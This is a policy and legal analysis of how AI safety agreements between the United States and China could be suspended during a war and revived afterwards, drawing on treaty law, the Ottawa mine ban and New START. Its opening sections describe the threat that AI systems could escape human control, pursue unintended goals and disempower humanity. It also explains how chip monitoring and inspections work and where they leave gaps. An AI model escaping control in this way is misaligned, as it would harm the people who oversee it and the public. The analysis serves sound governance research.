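# Designing AI safety agreements for wartime dormancy and postwar revival

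## What it means for an AI safety agreement to lie dormant

States sometimes agree to limit a dangerous technology and to let each other check compliance. Researchers have proposed such agreements for artificial intelligence (AI), usually with the United States and China as the essential parties. A war between the two countries would interrupt such an agreement, and its drafters can prepare for that.

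Suppose the two countries have capped the size of AI training runs, the long computing jobs in which a model learns from data, and that each keeps inspectors at the other's large data centres. They then go to war over something else, such as a blockade. The inspectors go home within days. Reports on who holds which chips stop arriving, and the council that settles disputes stops meeting. Neither government has renounced the agreement, but each can now carry out training runs of any size without the other seeing.

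The agreement may then end, continue in part, or lie dormant. If it is terminated, meaning that it legally ends, the two governments would have to negotiate a new agreement after the war to restore the same obligations. It continues in part if, for example, both sides bar inspectors but still observe the cap because they fear what could happen if they exceeded it. It is dormant if the parties are not performing its main obligations, but it has not ended and they mean to resume it. Revival is the agreement's return to operation, under the old text or a successor that takes over its functions.

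Suspension is a narrower, legal term for a pause in some or all of a treaty's obligations that leaves the treaty in existence. Dormancy describes what the parties do, whether or not the law allows it, so a treaty can be dormant without being suspended. Two belligerents (states taking part in the war) may stop performing their obligations without either suspending them, and each can then accuse the other of a breach when the fighting stops.

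A dormant agreement can also end without anyone deciding to end it. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026), a survey of how such agreements might end, describes the case of New START, the 2010 treaty in which the United States and Russia limited their long-range nuclear weapons. Russia announced in 2023 that it was suspending its participation, but the suspension did not pause the treaty's fixed term, which eventually ran out.

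### Why a gap would matter

The main risk that these agreements address is that people could lose control of an AI system and be unable to correct it or shut it down. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research organisation, explain this risk in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Engineers create a modern AI system by running an automated process that adjusts hundreds of billions of numerical weights or more, rather than by writing its behaviour line by line. Nobody can tell from those weights why the system made a choice or how it would act in an unfamiliar situation. If a sufficiently capable system came to pursue goals that its makers never intended, it might permanently disempower humanity. The MIRI team thinks extinction is a plausible result.

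People disagree about how likely this is. In a survey by Grace and colleagues, cited by the MIRI team, 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, once AI outperforms people at every task. Some government officials are nonetheless concerned. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes a letter of 29 November 2026 in which the heads of Britain's AI Security Institute told the prime minister that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

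Unlike a new missile, an AI system that escapes control threatens the state that built it as well as that state's enemy. Belligerents who accept this still share an interest in the limits while they fight, which is the best reason to think they would want to revive the agreement. But war also gives each of them stronger motives to break it. Finke expects that great powers would comply with a limit on AI more to protect their reputations than to avoid any material penalty. Finke adds that reputation is most valuable while states still gain from trading with one another, but belligerents have mostly given up that trade.

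A gap could do damage quickly. The MIRI plan leaves existing AI chips in place under monitoring. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a country that decided to flout the agreement might therefore get far before others could stop it, whereas a world that had dismantled its chips and chip factories might have a decade or more of warning. They also use an estimate that better algorithms have cut the computation needed to reach a given level of ability about threefold each year. If research went on at that pace through a three-year war, a training run at the old cap would achieve what had once taken 27 times as much computation, so the cap would be a much weaker limit. And if the war came in the years when AI systems capable of escaping human control are first built, when safety rules would matter most, even a well-prepared revival could come too late.

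Some critics doubt that there would be anything worth reviving. McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that states cheat on their legal commitments when their security is threatened, that AI treaties will never bind illiberal governments, and that rivals will not give each other the access to models, data and code that monitoring requires. If they are right about access, the agreement fails in peacetime and what happens to it in war hardly matters. Scher and colleagues try to avoid this problem by counting chips, which are expensive and hard to hide in large numbers, but they would also have inspectors look at code and data for mid-sized training runs. The claim about cheating is less damaging to a dormancy plan than it looks, because the plan already assumes that states will stop carrying out their commitments. The plan depends on states returning to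 those commitments once the threat has passed, which McBride and Thierer do not discuss.

### What exists to suspend in late 2026

As of December 2026, there are very few AI safety agreements that could lie dormant. No treaty between the United States and China limits the training of advanced AI. Scher and colleagues mention a much narrower 2024 understanding between the two countries that restricts AI control over nuclear weapons. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is legally binding, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

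The nearest thing to a standing institution is a network of government AI institutes. According to UK AISI (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute, its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. They founded it in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, the UK government, which became its coordinator, announced that it would be called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The new name fits the network's work. Its members compare methods of testing AI systems, and NAAIMES (2026), as the network now abbreviates itself, has issued a best-practice document on evaluation. NIST (2026), the American standards agency, described the network's discussions as a place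 to press for sound measurement and for US interests.

China is not a member of the network, so the network does no work between China and the United States that a war could interrupt. It could probably continue during such a war, but it would not provide a channel between the two countries afterward.

The most ambitious government proposal is days old. On 30 November 2026 the British Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies to which both China and the United States belong, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. It would rest on four guardrails:

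- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open with governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves good ends such as science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction. The announcement contains aims but no treaty text, and the G20 has so far had other priorities. *The AI Prosperity Compact* (2026), which the G20 adopted in September, opens with productivity and industrial growth. A Manchester Compact that was an ordinary summit declaration would create no legal obligations to suspend. It might still create habits of contact, but a war would break those too.

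### The two published proposals

Binding limits exist only in drafts. The most detailed draft, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, includes full articles and commentary. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents it as an agreement between the United States and China that other countries would join later. It is meant to halt progress towards artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at every mental task, until someone knows how to build it safely. The MIRI team thinks that could take decades, during which peace may not hold.

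Article IV bans any training run that uses more than 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about three times that for its V3 model. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and either side can refuse. Article V requires each party to place every sizeable cluster of AI chips in a declared facility. The threshold is the computing power of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in total in 2025 and would need two years of continuous work to reach the 10^24 FLOP cap. Each party files a register of its clusters within 120 days and updates it at least every 90 days. Article VIII restricts research into more efficient algorithms and chips because it would let developers do more under the same cap.

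Two bodies run the agreement. The Executive Council, which at first includes only the United States and China, acts by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body, a permanent staff under a director-general, tracks chips, reviews training runs and adjusts the thresholds, subject to a veto by either country. Challenge inspections, in which a team visits a suspected site at short notice, require the council's consensus. Once the council approves one, the host must give access within 24 hours. Article XII permits "Protective Actions" against anyone, party or not, who is trying to build superintelligence. These include sabotage, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.

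The Conditional AI Safety Treaty is looser. The Existential Risk Observatory, a campaigning research group, first proposed it in *Time* magazine in 2024, and Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed it into a list of provisions in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. Development above a threshold of computing power would require audits of the model and of the developer's security and risk management. National AI safety institutes would set the threshold and examine models during development. If they found a risk unacceptable, the states would have to ensure that development paused. The treaty would ideally cover both military and civilian models, and Scholefield and colleagues consider it workable only if both the United States and China join.

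### What the proposals provide for war

Neither proposal has a rule for war between its parties. In the MIRI draft, the articles on governance, training, chip clusters, research, inspections, disputes, use of force, amendment and withdrawal contain no clause on war, suspension or resumption. The recommendations for the Conditional AI Safety Treaty also lack such clauses, as well as any exit terms, but these omissions are less surprising because the recommendations are a list of provisions rather than a full legal text.

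In the opening case, most of the MIRI draft's procedures stop because they need both governments' approval. The council cannot order a challenge inspection, approve a budget or appoint a director-general when the four-year term runs out. The director-general can tighten a threshold alone in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Funding comes from the council's members, who are now at war with each other. The rule on mid-sized training runs requires an on-site inspector from the other side to sign, so without one, every new run above 10^22 FLOP becomes unlawful. Under a strict reading, the draft therefore freezes nearly all AI training when war breaks out, which is when both governments are least likely to accept a freeze.

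Withdrawing under Article XV would hardly help the belligerents. The agreement has unlimited duration, and a party may leave on 12 months' notice if extraordinary events related to the agreement's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. During those months it must either hand its chip clusters and chip-making equipment to control approved by the council, on which its enemy sits, or make them permanently inoperable. A belligerent would do neither. It would more likely ignore the agreement, which would then remain formally in force but have no rule for what comes next. That is still better for revival than a formal withdrawal.

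Article XII comes closest to the subject. It allows one party to bomb another's data centre while the agreement stays in force, and commits the parties not to retaliate against a measured strike or treat it as aggression. The article covers a single limited operation that ends when the threat ends. In a general war, each side could describe its attacks on the other's computing as Protective Actions, and the council meant to review such claims could not agree on a finding.

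The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would go dormant differently, because it leaves much of its work to national institutes, each of which could keep testing its own country's models during a war. Inspections and the sharing of results would stop, and military models would be the first to disappear from view. Reviving the treaty would mean reconnecting institutes that still existed, which would be easier than rebuilding a joint body, provided that China had an institute to reconnect. Scholefield and colleagues found no official national institute there in early 2025, only five institutions that together did similar work.

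Finke observes that exit terms in general have "received little attention" because early proposals concentrated on the restrictions themselves. Finke recommends a five-year agreement that the parties could extend by two years, with withdrawal allowed in extraordinary circumstances on four months' notice. The notice period is based on the fastest construction of a large AI data centre to date. This reasoning suits the danger Finke has in mind, an outside country that suddenly catches up, but the terms would serve dormancy badly. A belligerent could lawfully withdraw within six months of a war starting, and a war that began in the fourth year could outlast the agreement, since belligerents would be in no position to negotiate an extension.

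The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, one of the earlier treaties in Finke's survey, takes the opposite approach. A state that is party to an armed conflict cannot complete its withdrawal from the treaty until the conflict ends. Nobody has tested this rule, and no state with nuclear weapons has signed the treaty.

The lack of a dormancy clause in the AI drafts is easy to understand. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its writers as not well-versed in international law and offers its articles as an illustration. The omission would also be easy to repair in peacetime, because amendments to the MIRI draft take effect as soon as the Executive Council agrees. Washington and Beijing could together add a dormancy clause at any time before a war, but not during one.

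### The parts of a design for dormancy

International law has a default rule for treaties that do not mention war, and drafters need to know it before they decide whether to rely on it. They then have to specify in the dormancy clause which obligations pause, who can start the pause, and whether the treaty's term keeps running during it.

A dormant agreement also needs a caretaker secretariat, a reduced permanent staff that maintains an institution's legal existence, records and contacts while its members are at war. Under the MIRI draft, the secretariat's funding and leadership would both depend on a council that could no longer make decisions. The most useful record it would keep is a baseline, an agreed account of what each party held at a given date, which inspectors can use to check later changes. The most recent chip register could be 90 days old when a war begins.

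Finally, restarting the agreement requires someone with the authority to call the first meeting, inspectors who are ready to travel, and a quick way for the parties to tighten thresholds that wartime research has made too generous.

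## What war does to a treaty that does not mention war

Neither published draft of an AI agreement has a rule for war between its parties, so if war broke out, the governments would have to rely on general international law. Most of the law on treaties is in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a 1969 agreement on how states make, interpret and end treaties. Its negotiators set war aside in Article 73, under which the Convention does not prejudge any question about a treaty that may arise from an outbreak of hostilities between states.

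States at war cite the Convention anyway, because it contains the standard grounds for suspending a treaty. Robert Kolb, an international lawyer at the University of Geneva, goes through them in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine's Suspension of the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention* (2026), an article for the law-of-war institute at the US military academy. A state may suspend a treaty that has no suspension clause if:

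- all the parties consent;
- two or more parties agree, under certain conditions, to suspend it between themselves;
- the parties conclude a later treaty on the same subject;
- another party commits a material breach, meaning a serious violation;
- performance has become temporarily impossible;
- circumstances have changed fundamentally;
- diplomatic or consular relations have ended and the treaty cannot operate without them.

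These grounds are narrow. Impossibility means that a state physically cannot perform its obligations, and a military disadvantage does not count. Kolb notes that no international tribunal has accepted a claim of changed circumstances since the Convention came into force.

Article 72 requires the parties to a suspended treaty to avoid acts that would obstruct its resumption. Under a suspended AI agreement, a government would no longer have to admit inspectors, but it could violate this duty by destroying its chip records or removing monitoring equipment.

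### The 2011 articles

In 2004, the International Law Commission, a group of lawyers that drafts and clarifies international law for the United Nations, took up the question of how war affects treaties. Its *Draft Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties* (2011) consists of 18 articles and an annex. They are not a treaty. The UN General Assembly took note of them in 2011 and commended them to governments without deciding whether to turn them into one, and in 2014 it put that question off until 2017. Their authority depends on how well they reflect customary law, the rules that states create through their general practice, and this varies from one article to the next. Caflisch, the lawyer who steered the final draft, acknowledges in his introduction, *Articles on the Effects of Armed Conflicts on Treaties*, that some of the entries in the annex have little practice behind them.

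Under Article 3, the central rule, war does not by itself terminate or suspend a treaty, whether between enemies or between a belligerent and a neutral state. Caflisch explains that the Commission did not go so far as to presume that treaties continue, and that some, such as commercial treaties, may still lapse or be suspended because of what they regulate.

To determine what war does to a particular treaty, a lawyer first looks for terms in it about armed conflict, which prevail if they exist. If there are none, the lawyer applies the ordinary rules of interpretation to work out whether the parties meant the treaty to be open to suspension or termination in a war. If the answer is still unclear, the lawyer considers all the relevant factors under Article 6, including the treaty's subject, purpose and number of parties, and the war's territorial extent, intensity and duration.

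The annex then lists twelve types of treaty whose subject matter implies that they continue in wartime, at least in part. They include treaties on the laws of war, borders, human rights, the environment, shared rivers, diplomatic relations and the peaceful settlement of disputes, as well as treaties that found international organisations. Arms control treaties are not listed. The list is only indicative, so this omission does not mean that they stop, but a government that wanted one to continue would have to argue for that without the list's support.

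A belligerent that wants to suspend a treaty has to notify the other parties or the depositary, the government or official that keeps the treaty's text and passes on formal notices. Without notice, the treaty continues to apply. The notice takes effect on receipt, but any party may object within a "reasonable time", since the Commission thought a fixed deadline unrealistic in wartime. If a party objects, the states must seek a settlement by peaceful means such as negotiation, arbitration or a court case. According to Caflisch, the matter stays unresolved until they settle it, which two countries at war may not do for years. Delaying notice is also risky, because under Article 12 a state that knows the facts and acts as though the treaty still applies can lose its right to suspend.

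Two further articles depend on who started the war. A state acting in self-defence may suspend a treaty, in whole or in part, so far as performing it is incompatible with defending itself. An aggressor may not suspend or leave a treaty if it would benefit from doing so. On Caflisch's reading, this bar applies only after the UN Security Council has identified the aggressor, so it would be useless in a war between the United States and China, which can both veto that finding.

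Under Article 13, states can agree after a war to revive treaties that the war terminated or suspended. The Allies and Italy made such an agreement in their 1947 peace treaty. Suspended treaties may have an easier route. Their resumption depends on the same factors that justified the suspension, and Caflisch takes this to mean that one former belligerent can request it without the other's agreement. If the conditions behind the suspension have gone, the treaty should resume. That would be a large advantage for a dormant AI agreement, since neither government could demand concessions in return for its consent. But the article does not mention a unilateral request, and a government that did not want the agreement back would surely point that out.

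### Applying the articles to an AI agreement

Suppose the United States and China had signed something like the MIRI draft before the blockade that led to war. The dispute over whether the agreement still applied would begin with interpretation. A lawyer who wanted it to continue would point to its unlimited duration, its slow and burdensome exit process, and above all its purpose, and would argue that the parties are unlikely to have meant the limits to lapse in a war, since an AI system that escaped control would be as dangerous then as in peacetime. The opposing lawyer would reply that the scheme depends on inspectors from each country working inside the other, which nobody could have expected to continue between enemies. Both readings are reasonable, and the answer would probably differ from one obligation to another.

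Inspections would be the easiest to suspend. Admitting enemy officials to data centres that run military software is hard to reconcile with self-defence, and if the two countries had cut diplomatic relations, the inspectors might have no visas or immunity. The case for suspending the chip registers is similar, because an enemy could use an up-to-date list of computing sites to choose targets.

The cap on training runs is different because each side can comply with it without contact with the enemy. A government that wanted to exceed the cap would have to show that it was incompatible with the country's defence. It might argue that it needed a more capable model to break codes or direct drones. The other side could answer that a run above the cap endangers the country that carries it out, and so would not help defend it. That answer only persuades people who already accept the theory behind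 the agreement. The ban on research into more efficient chips would be harder to sustain, because better chips are used in radars and missiles as well as in AI training.

Under Article 11, suspension affects the whole treaty unless three conditions hold: the clauses in question can operate separately, accepting them was not an essential basis of the other party's consent, and continuing with the rest would not be unjust. Inspections would fail the second condition, because neither Washington nor Beijing would have accepted a cap that it could not check. A government that suspended only the inspections could therefore end up suspending the cap as well. The self-defence article allows partial suspension, but both sides would claim to be the defender. Drafters can avoid the problem by writing that the cap stays in force if inspections are suspended, because Article 11 applies only where the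 treaty does not provide otherwise.

The agreement's institutions would fare better than its limits. If the agreement set up its technical staff as an international organisation, the clauses creating it would fall within one of the annex's twelve types. The organisation could then keep its legal personality, and with it a claim to its premises and archives, while the obligations it had monitored were suspended. It would still need funding to pay its staff. The annex would not protect those obligations merely because they were in the same document, so it might be wise to create the organisation in a separate treaty, which a belligerent could leave in force while suspending the limits.

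A treaty would also be more likely to keep applying during a war if it had neutral parties as well as the two belligerents. Caflisch writes that a large number of parties outside the conflict may suggest that a treaty continues to apply. A cap on training runs is hard to suspend towards one country only. If the cap no longer applied between the United States and China, but the United States was still bound by it towards Brazil and Japan, an American training run over the cap would breach the treaty.

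### Ukraine and the mine ban treaty

The best recent test of how states use this law is Ukraine's attempt to suspend the 1997 Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention, usually called the Ottawa treaty. Its members promise "never under any circumstances" to use, make, stockpile or transfer anti-personnel mines. The treaty has no suspension clause, but Article 20 limits withdrawal in wartime. A withdrawal normally takes effect six months after the depositary receives the notice, but if the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, the withdrawal doesn't take effect until the conflict is over.

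Ukraine has been a party to the Ottawa Convention since 2006, but Russia never joined. Two lawyers in Ukraine's defence ministry, Inna Zavorotko and Oleksii Plotnikov, describe what followed in *Tentative Remarks on Ukraine's Suspension of the Ottawa Convention* (Lieber Institute, 2025), which they wrote in a personal capacity. Between 2015 and 2020, while Russian-backed forces were using mines in the east, Ukraine cut its stockpile from about 5.6 million mines to 3.4 million. In 2016 and 2018 it asked the treaty's members to address aggression by a country outside the treaty, and got no response. After the full-scale invasion of 2022, Russian forces laid at least thirteen types of anti-personnel mine.

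On 29 June 2025 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree that referred to withdrawal. The foreign ministry chose suspension instead, parliament passed the law on 15 July, and Ukraine notified the UN Secretary-General, the treaty's depositary, three days later. The one-sentence notice, reproduced in the United Nations' *Ukraine* (2025), cites the Vienna Convention but no specific article.

Ukraine based its reasoning, set out in the papers that accompanied the law, on Article 62 of the Vienna Convention, the rule about changed circumstances. A state invoking that rule must show that the original circumstances were an essential basis of the parties' consent, that the change has radically transformed the obligations they still have to perform, and that the parties did not foresee the change. Ukraine pointed to the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, in which Russia, Britain and the United States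 committed not to use force against it. It argued that it had relied on that assurance when it joined the mine ban and could not have foreseen a war with Russia. It also accused Russia's leaders of intending to exterminate Ukrainians as a nation, which would be a more fundamental change than the outbreak of an ordinary war.

In Kolb's stronger version of the argument, Ukraine may have consented on the implied condition that it would never have to fight without mines against a country that was free to use them. Critics could not defeat this argument just by showing that such a war was foreseeable, because the test is whether the parties actually foresaw it.

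Ukraine also has a good reply to the charge that it simply wanted to escape the treaty. According to the law's explanatory note, Ukraine rejected withdrawal because it shares the treaty's aims and intends to comply again once the military threat is over. Zavorotko and Plotnikov add that a suspending state remains a party and must not obstruct the treaty's return to operation. In effect, Ukraine wanted to make the treaty dormant for itself.

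The case against suspension rests on the treaty's purpose. *Challenging Ukraine's Mine Ban Treaty "Suspension"* (2025), by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that a promise covering all circumstances applies above all in war. Ukraine may not have imagined this particular war, but it knew it might one day fight a war when it joined a treaty that permits no reservations. Duncan Hollis, an American law professor, makes a related point in the Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2025) that the negotiators plainly foresaw that war would tempt members to leave, since they wrote Article 20 to stop them. That article does not make the rule depend on whether the enemy is also a member.

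Hollis also rejects the other legal justifications. Ukraine cannot cite Russia's use of mines as a breach, because Russia never accepted the ban. Even if it had, the Vienna Convention does not let states suspend humanitarian provisions that protect people in response to another state's violation. A plea of necessity fails because the promise allows no exceptions. The right of self-defence does not normally loosen the rules on how a country may fight.

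Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic also make a weaker argument, that states cannot invoke Article 62 in wartime at all because Article 73 excludes the outbreak of hostilities from the Convention. But if the Convention does not govern the effects of war, it does not forbid suspension either, and customary law governs the question. Caflisch disagrees with them and reads Article 18 of the 2011 articles as allowing a state to invoke a fundamental change of circumstances during an armed conflict. Lawyers on either side could cite a respectable authority.

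The objectors' best argument is Article 20, which delays a wartime withdrawal until the war ends. The 2011 articles give priority to a treaty's own terms for armed conflict, and the delay would be pointless if a state could suspend its obligations at will. Kolb considers whether the right to withdraw might include a right to take the smaller step of suspending. He concludes that if it does, the suspension must also wait until the war ends, by which time Ukraine would no longer need it. He thinks Ukraine still has to obey the treaty, though he leaves some room for the argument from changed circumstances and complains that nobody has properly answered it.

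Norwegian People's Aid's *States Parties Affirm* names Norway, Belgium, Austria, Switzerland, New Zealand and Colombia among the members that filed formal objections. Switzerland strongly condemned Russia's invasion and use of mines, but told the depositary that Ukraine's announcement had no legal effect. The members took up the question at their annual meeting in Geneva in December 2025. After what Norwegian People's Aid calls challenging negotiations, they adopted a final report stating that "The Convention does not allow the suspension of its operation and consequently its obligations." They also called on Ukraine to keep working within the treaty. According to the Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's official summary, New Zealand, speaking also for Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Panama, then stated for the record that the report had left out points raised by a majority of the speakers.

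The finding has not changed Ukraine's position. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reported on 3 December 2026 that Ukraine still described the treaty as suspended, while Canada, the UN and legal experts denied that suspension was possible. Zavorotko and Plotnikov had predicted this kind of stalemate, because the meeting of members has no power to judge violations and no court is obviously available. Hollis expected other governments to tolerate Ukraine's actions, even if unlawful, and try to talk it back into compliance, which is roughly what has happened so far.

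### Barring exit in wartime

The Ottawa treaty's rule on withdrawal is common among treaties on the conduct of war, and the nuclear weapons ban copies it. The rule seems attractive for AI, since it would stop a belligerent from formally leaving just as the limits began to hurt. But a state that expects a war, and knows that it cannot leave once the war begins, has a reason to leave early. Five of Russia's neighbours, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, withdrew from the Ottawa treaty while they were still at peace and could do so lawfully. The last of these withdrawals took effect in February 2026. Kolb worries that the rule may also discourage countries from joining such treaties.

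The danger would be greater for an AI agreement, because losing a single party could end it. The Ottawa treaty still has 162 members after five departures. If China left an agreement with the United States during a crisis over Taiwan, no agreement would be left to lie dormant. A bar on wartime exit would therefore need to come with a lawful way to pause the obligations that belligerents cannot perform, so that a government that feared a war could accept staying in the agreement.

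### What silence leaves in dispute

An AI agreement would also be easier to challenge than the mine ban. It probably would not qualify for the humanitarian-treaty exception that protects the mine ban from suspension for breach, so each belligerent could cite the other's violations as grounds for suspending it. The mine ban had many members, most of them not at war, who could meet and adopt a common view. Under the MIRI draft, that role would fall to a council on which the two enemies would have to agree.

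If the agreement did not mention war, its members could end the war with three incompatible accounts of its status. One government might say the agreement had been paused and should now resume. Its rival might say wartime violations had broken it, which would be grounds to terminate it and demand new terms. Neutral members, like those at the Geneva meeting, might insist it had applied throughout.

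Whether war pauses a treaty's cap on training runs affects what governments will disclose afterwards. If the cap was paused, a wartime run above it was lawful, and the government can declare it to inspectors. If the cap still applied, declaring the run means admitting a violation, so the government has a reason to hide the model it produced. Inspectors trying to restart the agreement would need to know about those models. Drafters can remove this reason for concealment by settling, before any war, which obligations pause and what each side must disclose when they resume.

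## How to write a clause that suspends an agreement and restarts it

Drafters deciding in advance which obligations pause in a war can start from two naval treaties from between the world wars. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped the total tonnage of battleships and aircraft carriers for the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. The London Naval Treaty of 1936, agreed by the United States, France, Britain and several British dominions after Japan left the negotiations, was looser and mainly limited the size and guns of individual ships.

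### The two naval clauses

Each treaty had an article on what a party could do if it went to war. The table compares Article XXII of the Washington treaty with Article 24 of the London treaty. The Washington text comes from *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922) in Foreign Relations of the United States, and the London text comes from NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*.

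| | Washington, 1922 | London, 1936 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The party is in a war that affects its naval defence | The party is in a war that materially affects its naval needs |
| Who judges | That party alone | That party alone |
| Notice | Before suspending | Promptly, with no duty to wait |
| List of suspended obligations | Not required | Required |
| Other parties | Consult on temporary changes; if they fail to agree, any of them may suspend | Consult on what each may suspend; if they fail to agree, any of them may suspend |
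| Protected obligations | Articles XIII and XVII | None |
| When fighting stops | Suspension ends, and a conference considers changes | The parties consult to fix a date for resumption and agree any amendments |

Under either trigger, the war could be against anyone, including a country outside the treaty, as long as the government concerned thought that its naval defence was affected. No other party could overrule that opinion.

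The Washington treaty had only two articles that no power could suspend, and both were narrow. Article XIII barred the parties from converting ships back into warships once they had agreed to scrap them. Article XVII barred a power at war from using warships that its shipyards were building for another country, as Britain had done in August 1914 when it took two battleships ordered by the Ottoman Empire. The first rule preserved a reduction that would have been hard to negotiate again, and the second protected countries outside the war. An AI agreement could include similar rules for chips that a party has agreed to retire and for computing capacity that it hosts for a neutral customer.

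The London drafters improved the notice provision but weakened the restart. Under the Washington text, a power could suspend its obligations only "for the period of hostilities", so they would have returned when the fighting stopped, whatever the later conference decided. Under the London text, they would have returned on a date that the parties still had to agree on, and there was no fallback date if they could not. The change had a practical reason, since a navy that had expanded during a war could hardly comply with peacetime limits as soon as a ceasefire began. But the drafters could have allowed a fixed number of months to return to those limits.

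The treaty did set fixed periods elsewhere. Under Article 25, if a country outside the treaty built an oversized ship, a party that wanted to exceed the limits in response had to explain its plans, consult the other parties, and generally wait three months. War was the only emergency in which a party could suspend all its obligations immediately.

### What happened to the London treaty

Britain declared war on Germany on 3 September 1939 and suspended the treaty the same day. Its note, which the U.S. State Department (1939) quoted back to the British ambassador in Washington, suspended "all of the obligations" in one sentence. The U.S. government (1939) received identical notes for India on 6 September and for Australia and New Zealand on 11 September. Canada also suspended the whole treaty on 11 September (Simmons, 1939, *The Chargé in Canada (Simmons) to the Secretary of State*). France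 did the same in a note dated 10 September (Bullitt, 1939, *The Ambassador in France (Bullitt) to the Secretary of State*).

The duty to specify the suspended obligations therefore achieved nothing, because governments could satisfy it with the word "all". Germany was not a party to the treaty, so these governments were releasing themselves from obligations to one another because of a war with a country outside it.

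The United States was neutral, and Article 24 required the remaining parties to consult about what each could suspend. On 21 September the American secretary of state, Hull, in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in France (Bullitt)*, asked the French and Italian governments what they intended to do and announced that Washington meant to suspend. On 2 October Hull (1939), in *The Secretary of State to the Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Kennedy)*, suspended all American obligations, citing earlier suspensions by several other parties. He was still asking Italy, which had joined the treaty late, about its plans. Seven governments had dropped every limit within a month, and one of them was not at war.

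The public could easily have missed the difference between suspending the treaty and ending it. A New Zealand newspaper report, archived on Papers Past as *Naval Treaty*, had the headline "Revoked by Britain".

The limits never came back. One explanation is that the treaty expired before the war ended. Article 27 kept it in force until 31 December 1942, and nothing in Article 24 extended that term. When hostilities ceased in 1945, the parties were therefore no longer obliged to meet and set a date for restoring the limits. The war also ended the plan for a successor treaty in Article 28, under which Britain was to open talks in late 1940 about a conference in 1941.

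The expiry date explains why the obligations did not return in law, but the former parties also did not want them back. They were free to write a new naval treaty after 1945 and did not. The old one had been weak from the start. Davis (1936), who led the American delegation, regretted in his statement on ratification that Japan and Italy had not signed and that the treaty no longer limited total tonnage. The encyclopedia entry *London Naval Treaties* describes it as powerless without Japan, Germany and Italy, and adds that by 1938 the signatories had already revised the limits on the largest ships. By the end of the war the German and Japanese fleets were gone, and aircraft carriers had displaced battleships, the treaty's main concern. If the treaty's term had stopped running during the war, the parties would still have had a duty to hold a meeting in 1945, but they would probably have used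 it to end the treaty.

### New START ran out while suspended

New START is a better test, because both sides still valued its limits when Russia suspended it. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It came into force in February 2011 for ten years. *Sealing Pandora's Box* (Johnson 2025) explains that the two governments could extend it once, by up to five years. They used the full five years in 2021, so the treaty could not be extended past 5 February 2026.

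New START had a withdrawal clause but no suspension clause. *Has New START Reached a Dead End?* (Parsie, 2024) traces how Russia stopped implementing the treaty in stages after invading Ukraine. Moscow barred inspections in August 2022, postponed a meeting of the treaty's joint commission in November, and announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty. It argued that American support for Ukraine had fundamentally changed the circumstances, and that the United States was itself in material breach. The U.S. State Department's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) called the suspension "legally invalid". Washington then withheld its own data, notifications and inspections.

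Each government promised to respect the numerical limits until the treaty expired, even though inspections had stopped. The State Department judged that Russia had probably stayed within the warhead limit in 2023. It could not be sure, because missiles and bombers are much easier to count by satellite than the warheads on them.

The promises ended when the treaty did. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep the limits for at least another year. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained in its *Statement of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Russia Concerning the Expiration* (2026) that Washington had never formally replied, and concluded that neither country had any obligations left. According to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), President Donald Trump turned the offer down, and Secretary of State Marco Rubio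 called for a new kind of arms control that included China.

No binding arrangement has replaced New START. Two days after the treaty expired, *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned reports of a "handshake deal" to avoid drastic steps for six months while the two sides talked. If that deal existed, it ended in August. On 19 November 2026, Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026), and Reuters found no timetable for the talks (*Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026). No negotiations on a successor were under way in December.

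When Russia suspended the treaty, almost three years of its term remained. If the suspension had also paused the term, those years would still be available today. The treaty might still have ended, since an American government that wanted China included could have withdrawn. But to withdraw, that government would have had to declare that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, whereas it could let the treaty expire without doing anything.

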